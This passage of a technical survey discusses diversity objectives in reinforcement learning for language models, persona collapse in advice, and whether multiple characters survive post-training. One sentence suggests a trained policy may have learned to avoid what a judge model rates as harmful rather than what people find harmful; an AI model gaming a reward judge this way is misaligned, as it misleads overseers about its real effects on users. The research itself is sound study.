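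The computation needed to estimate a partition function also varies widely. GFlowRL uses the existing rollouts, while FlowRL trains a small extra network. Estimating the reference model's probability for each meaning from 100 samples would require 12.5 times as many responses as a group of eight. FRPO needs no extra passes through a network and adds about ten lines of code to GRPO.

Training for variety can also save computation later, since drawing more samples from a narrow model may add few new answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew eight answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. On programming problems with several hundred valid results, about 500 draws produced between one and four distinct results. Combining answers from two models covered more solutions than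 using either alone, and may take less computation than retraining.

### Comparisons on the same budget

A comparison of several diversity objectives at equal total computation is hard to find. The nearest ones hold the data, the number of steps or the number of rollouts fixed:

- d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with eight other methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. Replay had the best overall accuracy and variety, but it performs an extra training update.
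- Moussa and colleagues trained GRPO and three alternatives for 100 steps on the same data. Their own method also used an archive that took additional computation to build.
- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compared bonuses at small scale with the same data and clipping. An entropy bonus and a novelty bonus both reached 28.0% at pass@32, but the entropy run began to deteriorate after five steps. Two methods that added entropy to the advantage reached only 17.0% and 14.0%.
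- *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that DIVER improved only narrowly on GRPO with Qwen3-8B-Base, mostly at large k. An entropy bonus gave almost the same results as GRPO and was worse at small k.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses one training pipeline for its method and five diversity-preserving baselines, but training steps can still take different amounts of time. If a diversity method's classifier makes each step take 25% longer, a fair comparison would give GRPO 125 steps for every 100 with the classifier. The extra steps might make GRPO more accurate and less varied, which would shrink the diversity method's lead in accuracy but increase its lead in variety.

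The present evidence doesn't support a general ranking, but it does suggest that entropy is a poor substitute for useful variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that DQO raised entropy substantially during training, but concluded that higher entropy doesn't necessarily improve reasoning.

### When one answer is wanted

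Variety makes a policy less predictable, even when every answer is good. Under the tenth-power target above, two samples give the same response only 25% of the time. This variation may be welcome in a list of story ideas, but it is a problem when a company must apply the same refund rule to every customer, or when another program depends on getting the same output for the same input. Someone who gets opposite advice on different days may reasonably trust neither answer.

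Variety also makes testing harder. One sample is enough to reveal a mistake if a policy always gives the same response, but if responses vary and only 1% contain the mistake, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Lowering the temperature restores some consistency, but it doesn't always recover the best answer. Under the tenth-power target, the best response is also the most probable. But if training has given five good responses equal probability, small errors in the policy determine which one is most probable, and a slight change in the prompt may select another. MoDA's optional roles offer more control than temperature does.

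## Whether several characters survive

A character has to stay consistent from one answer to the next, so researchers have to look at which answers occur together to find out whether several characters survive training.

### The same variety with and without characters

Suppose two models advise the user whose friend has asked to borrow rent money. The user asks about the loan in the first turn and about a flatmate who never cleans in the second. Model A is stern in both turns in half of its conversations and gentle in both turns in the other half. Model B chooses stern or gentle independently at each turn, with equal probability.

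| First turn, second turn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, stern | 50% | 25% |
| Stern, gentle | 0% | 25% |
| Gentle, stern | 0% | 25% |
| Gentle, gentle | 50% | 25% |

On either turn alone, both models are stern half the time, so the uncertainty about their tone is 1 bit. They differ in mutual information, the amount by which knowing the tone of one turn reduces uncertainty about the other:

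I = H(first turn) + H(second turn) − H(both turns)

The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for model A and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for model B. A model that is always stern also scores 0, because its tone never varies. Mutual information is therefore high only if a model has more than one character and keeps the same one throughout a conversation. If model A changed its tone in one conversation out of ten, it would score 0.53 bits.

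Measuring the variety of whole conversations doesn't solve the problem, because model B, which has no characters, still looks more varied. The entropy of both turns together is 1 bit for model A and 2 bits for model B. Over ten turns, it would be 1 bit for model A and 10 bits for model B.

Mutual information can be high even when a model treats all users by one rule. For example, a model that is gentle with everyone in distress and stern with everyone else will keep the same tone throughout most conversations. Researchers can rule this out by sending identical messages in every conversation. They also need many conversations, because small samples produce apparent links by chance. With five possible tones and no real link, the estimate would average about 0.7 bits with 16 conversations and about 0.03 bits with 400.

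### Diversity objectives across turns and prompts

A diversity reward that compares responses to one prompt could turn model A into model B. Suppose the first reply in a conversation was stern, and that seven of eight sampled second replies are stern and one is gentle, all of equal quality. If the classifier treats stern and gentle advice as different, DARLING multiplies the quality of the gentle reply by 1 and that of each stern reply by 1/7. Training then moves the second turn towards an even split between stern and gentle replies, whatever the tone of the first. This can happen only if the training prompts include later turns. With single-turn prompts, the reward favours neither keeping a character nor dropping one.

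The earlier results for DARLING, DQO and FlowRL all compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't distinguish model A from model B. Spectrum Tuning comes closer because some of its tasks involve predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose an objective that does count across prompts. They start from the usual reward and KL penalty and add a penalty on the mix of perspectives:

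maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that express each perspective, q is the share that the developer wants, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. (The paper's notation uses the inverse of each weight.) The paper proves that, for a single prompt, the best policy keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each perspective and changes only the perspectives' shares. The number of ways to word a perspective therefore doesn't affect its target share q.

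In the earlier example of two equally common answers with a reward gap of 0.5, the ordinary objective made the better answer 148 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1. If each answer represents a perspective and q is an even split, the ratio becomes exp(0.5/(β + λ)), which is 2.7 for the same β and λ = 0.4.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve a given value and another to place each response on a scale between two opposing stances. It pools these ratings over all relevant prompts because treating each prompt separately would take too many samples. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the mix of stances on one value closer to its target while a reward pushed the policy toward one stance on another value.

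Pooling ignores which responses occur together, so it can't detect characters either. Suppose model C is always stern about money and always gentle about flatmates, and the two subjects come up equally often.

| Model | Variety on one prompt | Mix over all prompts | Information shared between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one tone per conversation | 1 bit | 50:50 | 1 bit |
| B: a new tone at each turn | 1 bit | 50:50 | 0 bits |
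| C: one tone per subject | 0 bits | 50:50 | 0 bits |

All three models meet a pooled target of 50:50, but only model A has several characters. Dierking and colleagues consider pooling the more natural choice for a deployed model, since users rarely need the same request to produce a different stance each time. Pooling is sensible if the aim is a fair overall mix.

### Three senses in which a character can survive

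Model A samples its characters by default, without instruction from the user. A character can also survive on request, as when a normally gentle model becomes stern if the user asks and stays that way. In a weaker sense, it can survive internally, when the model no longer behaves that way even on request but its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) still carry the information needed to do so. A model can lose a character in one of these senses without losing it in the others.

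### The default: one reassuring stance

The most detailed study of defaults in personal advice is by Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They use "persona" for the stance of a single reply, which may properly change with the situation, and distinguish it from an assistant's lasting identity. A judge model scores each reply on how soothing or challenging it is, and on whether it supports the person's own judgement and a realistic view of the situation. The scores define five personas, illustrated here with invented replies about the rent:

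| Persona | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Comfort that supports the person's own judgement | "It's hard to refuse a friend. What could you lend without resenting it?" |
| Stoic | Constructive challenge | "You say you can't afford this. What stops you from telling her so?" |
| Technician | Neutral, practical help | "Agree on a repayment date and put it in writing." |
| Enabler | Comfort that avoids the problem | "Follow your heart. She's sure to pay you back." |
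| Doomer | Challenge that offers no way forward | "She's using you, and she'll do it again." |

Kumar and colleagues collected 1,280 situations from 14 kinds of Reddit discussion and compared the top-rated human reply to each with replies from three frontier models. Newer versions have since replaced those models. They summarised the mix of personas as an effective number, which ranges from 1 to 5. The table shows the result under three judges.

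| Replies | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.87 | 4.65 | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.01 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.24 | 2.82 | 2.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.45 | 3.10 | 2.78 |

The main analysis uses GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, which classified 91.3–99.8% of the models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. The size of this gap depends heavily on the judge. On the scale for judgement and realism, GPT-5.4-nano gave exactly the same score as one of the authors only 47% of the time. But the models' replies were less varied than the human ones under all three judges, so that finding is fairly secure.

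The effective number doesn't count characters, because it pools one reply to each of many different situations, as in the case of model C. The human figure of 3.87 also mixes two sources of variety, since different people wrote the replies and they were responding to different problems. The problems clearly mattered: the share of human replies outside the Healer class ranged from 26% in discussions of domestic violence to 93% where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A single wise adviser could produce such a range, as could a crowd of advisers with only one stance each.

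In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the Healer share rose from 26.9% before post-training to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% in the finished Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo's Think version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning.

### Imitation restored the variety but not the quality

Kumar and colleagues tried to remedy this by training Olmo's Instruct model on human advice in three forms: the human reply alone, a short plan followed by the reply, and a reconstructed line of reasoning followed by the reply. The effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, matching or exceeding that of the human replies in the same test.

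Much of the added variety was bad advice. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57–68% of the imitation models' replies were classified as Doomer. When the human reply offered constructive comfort, 27–31% of their replies were classified as Enabler, compared with 12.5% of the original model's.

In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked six systems' replies to each of four situations. They placed each imitation model above the original in 23–25% of rankings for what the advice seeker would want now, and 25–26% for what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitations as less truthful and more harmful, by more than a point on seven-point scales. Human forum replies differ from a model's in wording, tone and format as well as stance, so the study can't show how much of the raters' dislike was about stance.

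This training would have scored as a success on diversity measures, because a policy becomes more varied when it adds contempt and false comfort to its default behavior.

### Thirteen ways to teach a stance

Kumar and colleagues then looked for training that would teach the model when to change its stance without copying human wording. They compared 13 recipes: the three kinds of imitation, five that select from a fixed pool of model-written replies, three kinds of online reinforcement learning, and two that combine selection with reinforcement learning. The best combination works as follows:

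1. A language model reads each situation and its human reply, and reconstructs what an adviser might have noticed about the person's needs.
2. The Instruct model writes three ordinary replies and three guided by that reconstruction.
3. A judge model compares each reply with the human one on the two scales, and fine-tuning teaches the policy to write the reply whose stance is closest.
4. In a second stage, the policy writes eight replies to each situation and GRPO rewards their quality. The reward averages ratings of tone, understanding, truthfulness, harm and unnecessary length, and the judge doesn't see the human reply.

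The finished model receives only the user's situation as input. In the table, persona fit is the percentage of replies whose stance matches the constructive form of the human reply's stance. The target is Stoic if the human reply was Doomer and Healer if it was Enabler. Pushback means that a challenge is central to the reply and made without contempt. The last two columns show changes in rating from the original model. Two judge models supplied these scores.

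| Training | Persona fit | Pushback where needed | Pushback where not needed | Truthfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Imitation of human replies | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 | +1.44 |
| Reference-guided fine-tuning | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Quality reward alone | 31.4% | 28.6% | 2.8% | +0.64 | −0.32 |
| Fine-tuning, then quality reward | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 | −0.36 |

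The model trained with the combined recipe challenged people almost as often as the model trained by imitation when a challenge was needed, and about half as often when it wasn't. A persona fit of 40.7% is still modest, and agreement with a single human reply doesn't prove that the advice is good.

Some of the improvement requires little or no selection. Fine-tuning on a guided reply chosen at random gave a persona fit of 30.2%, only 2.4 points lower than fine-tuning on the closest one. A prompt that told the original model to consider its stance before answering reached 35.3% without training. But with that prompt, the model still pushed back in 13.2% of the cases that needed it, so the prompt mostly improved the choice between comfort and practical help.

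Another 159 experienced advice-givers compared the original model with three trained ones. They ranked the model trained with the combined recipe above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. They also rated its replies as slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points, although both judge models had predicted less harm. The training reward included lower harm ratings, so the policy may have learned to avoid what a judge model rates as harmful but not what people find harmful.

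The raters were assessing advice to strangers, and nobody followed up with the advice seekers. The study also used only single replies, so it gives no evidence about whether a model would do well at comforting someone first and challenging them later in the conversation, as a friend might.

### Characters on request

Asking for a stance helps, but not always much, even when the model can produce it. When Kumar and colleagues drew six replies from the original Instruct model, at least one offered a constructive challenge in 7.9% of the situations that called for it. In a smaller matched comparison, supplying the human reply's scores raised this to 21.7%, and supplying the reconstructed reasoning raised it to 23.1%.

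Researchers compared variation within and between simulated people before most of the training methods in the earlier sections existed. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked 7-billion-parameter models which colour they associated with each of 199 words. They simulated 150 people, either with short biographies and other prompts or by raising the sampling temperature, and collected two answers per word from each. In the human data, one person's two answers resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. No model matched the human score for variation between individuals, and models trained on preferences generally scored lower than similar models without that training.

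However, the printed formula for that score can't distinguish model A from model B. For each person, it takes the absolute difference between the distance between their own two colours and their average distance to other people's colours. It then averages these differences and divides by √2. Suppose there are only two colours, equally common and 40 units apart. If each simulated person keeps one colour, the distance within each person is 0 and the average distance to others is 20, so the difference is 20. If everyone picks afresh each time, the distance within a person is either 0 or 40, so the difference is again 20. Both populations score 14.1, close to the human value of 15.8. The models' low scores show little variation of either kind, but a high score would not have proved that they contained individuals.

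In a second, more informative task from the same paper, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated whether their answers fell into groups with different underlying concepts. Pairs of human participants agreed on about half of the judgements. The simulated people agreed about as often or less, yet the estimated probability of distinct groups was generally lower among them than among the humans. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the variation between simulated people did not reflect structured differences in their concepts. Model B would show the same pattern of variation without distinct groups.

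### Populations that vary in the wrong places

The newer *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models much richer characters to play. The researchers wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, politics, hobbies and personality traits. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each character, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

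Three measures describe the simulated population. Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close their human neighbours are. Uniformity is about 0.5 for an irregular, natural spread and approaches 1 when people form tight clusters. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. The last column comes from a separate task, in which each simulated person wrote three self-introductions. It gives the share of the variation in language that lay between people rather than among one person's three attempts.

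| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Variation between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 34% |
| After persona fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 23% |
| After persona fine-tuning and RL | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 17% |

Reinforcement learning for role-play made the answers vary in more ways (complexity rose from 4.6 to 6.8) but cover less of the human range (coverage fell from 0.56 to 0.38). The share of variation between simulated people hardly changed, so their writing was no more distinct from one another's. This comparison is approximate because Xiao and colleagues trained the intermediate model themselves to resemble a stage of the final one. They also had no models from before alignment, so they couldn't measure how much of the original narrowness came from pretraining.

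Variety can be misleading, as it is with the commercial role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her. Its answers were the most complex of all and had an almost ideal spread, but they lay nearly outside the human range. In its self-introductions, 83% of the variation was between attempts by the same person, so most of the variety came from sampling rather than from differences between characters.

Simulated people who follow their profiles closely tend to become caricatures. In every model that ranked people accurately by their assigned trait levels, the average gap between the "high" and "low" groups was more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues' comparison with ordinary human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5 exaggerates the problem, because those groups weren't chosen for being high or low on the trait. But the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed human population on a trait would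 differ by about 4.1 standard deviations, so the models' gaps, which reached 13.7, are still far too large.

### Keeping a requested character under a correctness reward

Reinforcement learning with a checker gives no credit for staying in character. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, model this as a filter on styles. If μ is the probability that a style leads to a correct answer, training multiplies that style's original probability by

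1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · μ

and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, this is nearly proportional to μ. Suppose a user asks for a kindergartener's explanation of a maths problem. The original model writes like a kindergartener 90% of the time, with a 20% success rate, and like a mathematician 10% of the time, with an 80% success rate. After ideal training with a small β, the kindergartener's share falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. The character loses probability only because it solves fewer problems.

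PerMix-RLVR adds a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt of each training problem and otherwise uses standard GRPO. Oh et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, then tested it with 16 other personas on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems. They also tested it on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark that scores how consistently a model keeps an assigned identity.

| Training | Accuracy, average persona | Accuracy, worst persona | Role-play consistency |
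|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
| GRPO | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| GRPO with personas (PerMix-RLVR) | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Ordinary training slightly weakened role-play, but adding personas to the prompts raised it above its original level. The method is easy to add to a training run because it needs no reward for diversity or style. However, the main role-play table has no margins of error, and a difference of 0.13 in the consistency score may be noise. Oh and colleagues also report that a judge found Llama-3.1-8B more like a kindergartener than the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-32B was, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the training.

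The two goals also conflict for some characters. A convincing kindergartener should fail at competition mathematics, but PerMix-RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of persona. The characters it preserves can therefore differ more easily in manner than in knowledge or judgement. This suits a tutor who explains things at a child's level, but it is a flaw in a simulated classroom.

### When the model stops following the request

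Dierking and colleagues found in controlled experiments that training a model towards one viewpoint can weaken its ability to adopt the opposite one. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which the two answers expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They tested supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1.

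With supervised fine-tuning, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions very early in the first pass through the data. At first they could usually still take either side when instructed, but this ability declined as training continued. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the training data left out. With DPO and reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse.

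Some models that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in free text, though this ability also declined with more training. Multiple-choice results therefore overstate how quickly a requested viewpoint disappears. The training was also deliberately extreme, since the usual setting marked the same side as correct on every question. Commercial post-training combines many aims, so the experiments show that this kind of loss is possible but don't measure how much of it occurs in current assistants.

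### What remains inside the model

A model may fail to adopt a requested viewpoint because it doesn't recognise which answer expresses it, or it may recognise the answer but not give it. To test this, Dierking and colleagues showed the model both answers and asked which one matched a described viewpoint. Recognition and the ability to follow the request declined together, and in most cases where the model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to recognise the answer.

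A small amount of further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone raised both recognition and the ability to follow requests from near zero to over 90% in the most heavily trained Llama models. These models largely kept their trained default. The quick recovery suggests the earlier training had made the viewpoint hard to reach without erasing it. However, the two kinds of question have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

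Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict from the user's message which of the three constructive stances would fit. The table compares the probe's accuracy with how often the model's own reply took the fitting stance. Both figures are averaged equally over the three stances, so a random choice would score 33%.

| Model | Probe | Reply |
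|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Imitation of human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then quality reward | 62.3% | 44.9% |

The gap was widest for constructive challenge. The probe identified 75% of the situations that called for it, but the original model's replies provided it in only 5%. The combined recipe improved the replies without improving the probe, which suggests that it trained the model to use information it already had.

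It is less clear how much of that information came from the model's own processing. A probe that read only the embeddings of the words in the user's message, before the model had processed them, scored 59.9%. Most of the probe's success may therefore come from simple cues, such as the words people use to describe a betrayal. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

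Kumar and colleagues tried to close the gap by steering the model instead of training it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it writes. Steering away from sycophancy raised needed pushback from 16% to only 20%, which suggests that making a model less agreeable is not enough to make it a good critic. A direction derived from the trained models' constructive challenges raised needed pushback to 39%, but also raised unneeded pushback from 1% to 5%. Another direction, meant to turn destructive challenge into constructive challenge, did not do so in an imitation model and made its replies worse.

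Both experiments concern single viewpoints or stances, so neither shows that a model retains a complete character, with its own values and judgement, that the right prompt could elicit.

### One character or several?

There is a good case for giving an assistant one stable character, because users can learn what to expect from it and developers can test it. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that uncontrolled drift away from a model's usual assistant persona can increase harmful behaviour. If characters were sampled by default, as in model A, half of the people asking about domestic violence would get a stern adviser by chance. Human replies to such posts were mostly comforting, but most replies to people judged to be in the wrong were not. When the situation indicates which stance fits, it is better to choose that stance than to choose at random.

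A stable character can change its tone from one reply to the next. A good doctor comforts one patient and warns another out of the same values. Kumar and colleagues' results support giving one character a wider range of stances. Their raters disliked the imitation models, which also suggests that people don't value variety when it comes with worse advice.

The case for several characters is strongest where reasonable people disagree about values. A single default will suit some users and not others, however well it judges the situation. A single default also makes errors more uniform. Suppose one character gives bad advice on 10% of questions. If 1,000 people ask one of those questions, all of them get bad advice. With ten equally common characters, each wrong on a different tenth of the questions, about 100 of the 1,000 would get bad advice on any given question. The average amount of bad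 advice is the same, but people who compare answers can notice the disagreement.

Most of these benefits don't require a model to sample characters by default. Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default can be a useful fallback as long as context can override it. In their example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. For an ordinary assistant, it seems better to have one default character with a wide range of stances, and others it can reliably adopt on request. MoDA's numbered roles are one way to make such requests, though its reward only makes the roles differ on each prompt and doesn't require any role to stay the same across prompts.

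Simulated populations are different because a simulated survey or crowd needs many characters in realistic proportions. Training for this would have to reward both consistency within each character and differences between characters, and would need human data to show which differences are realistic.
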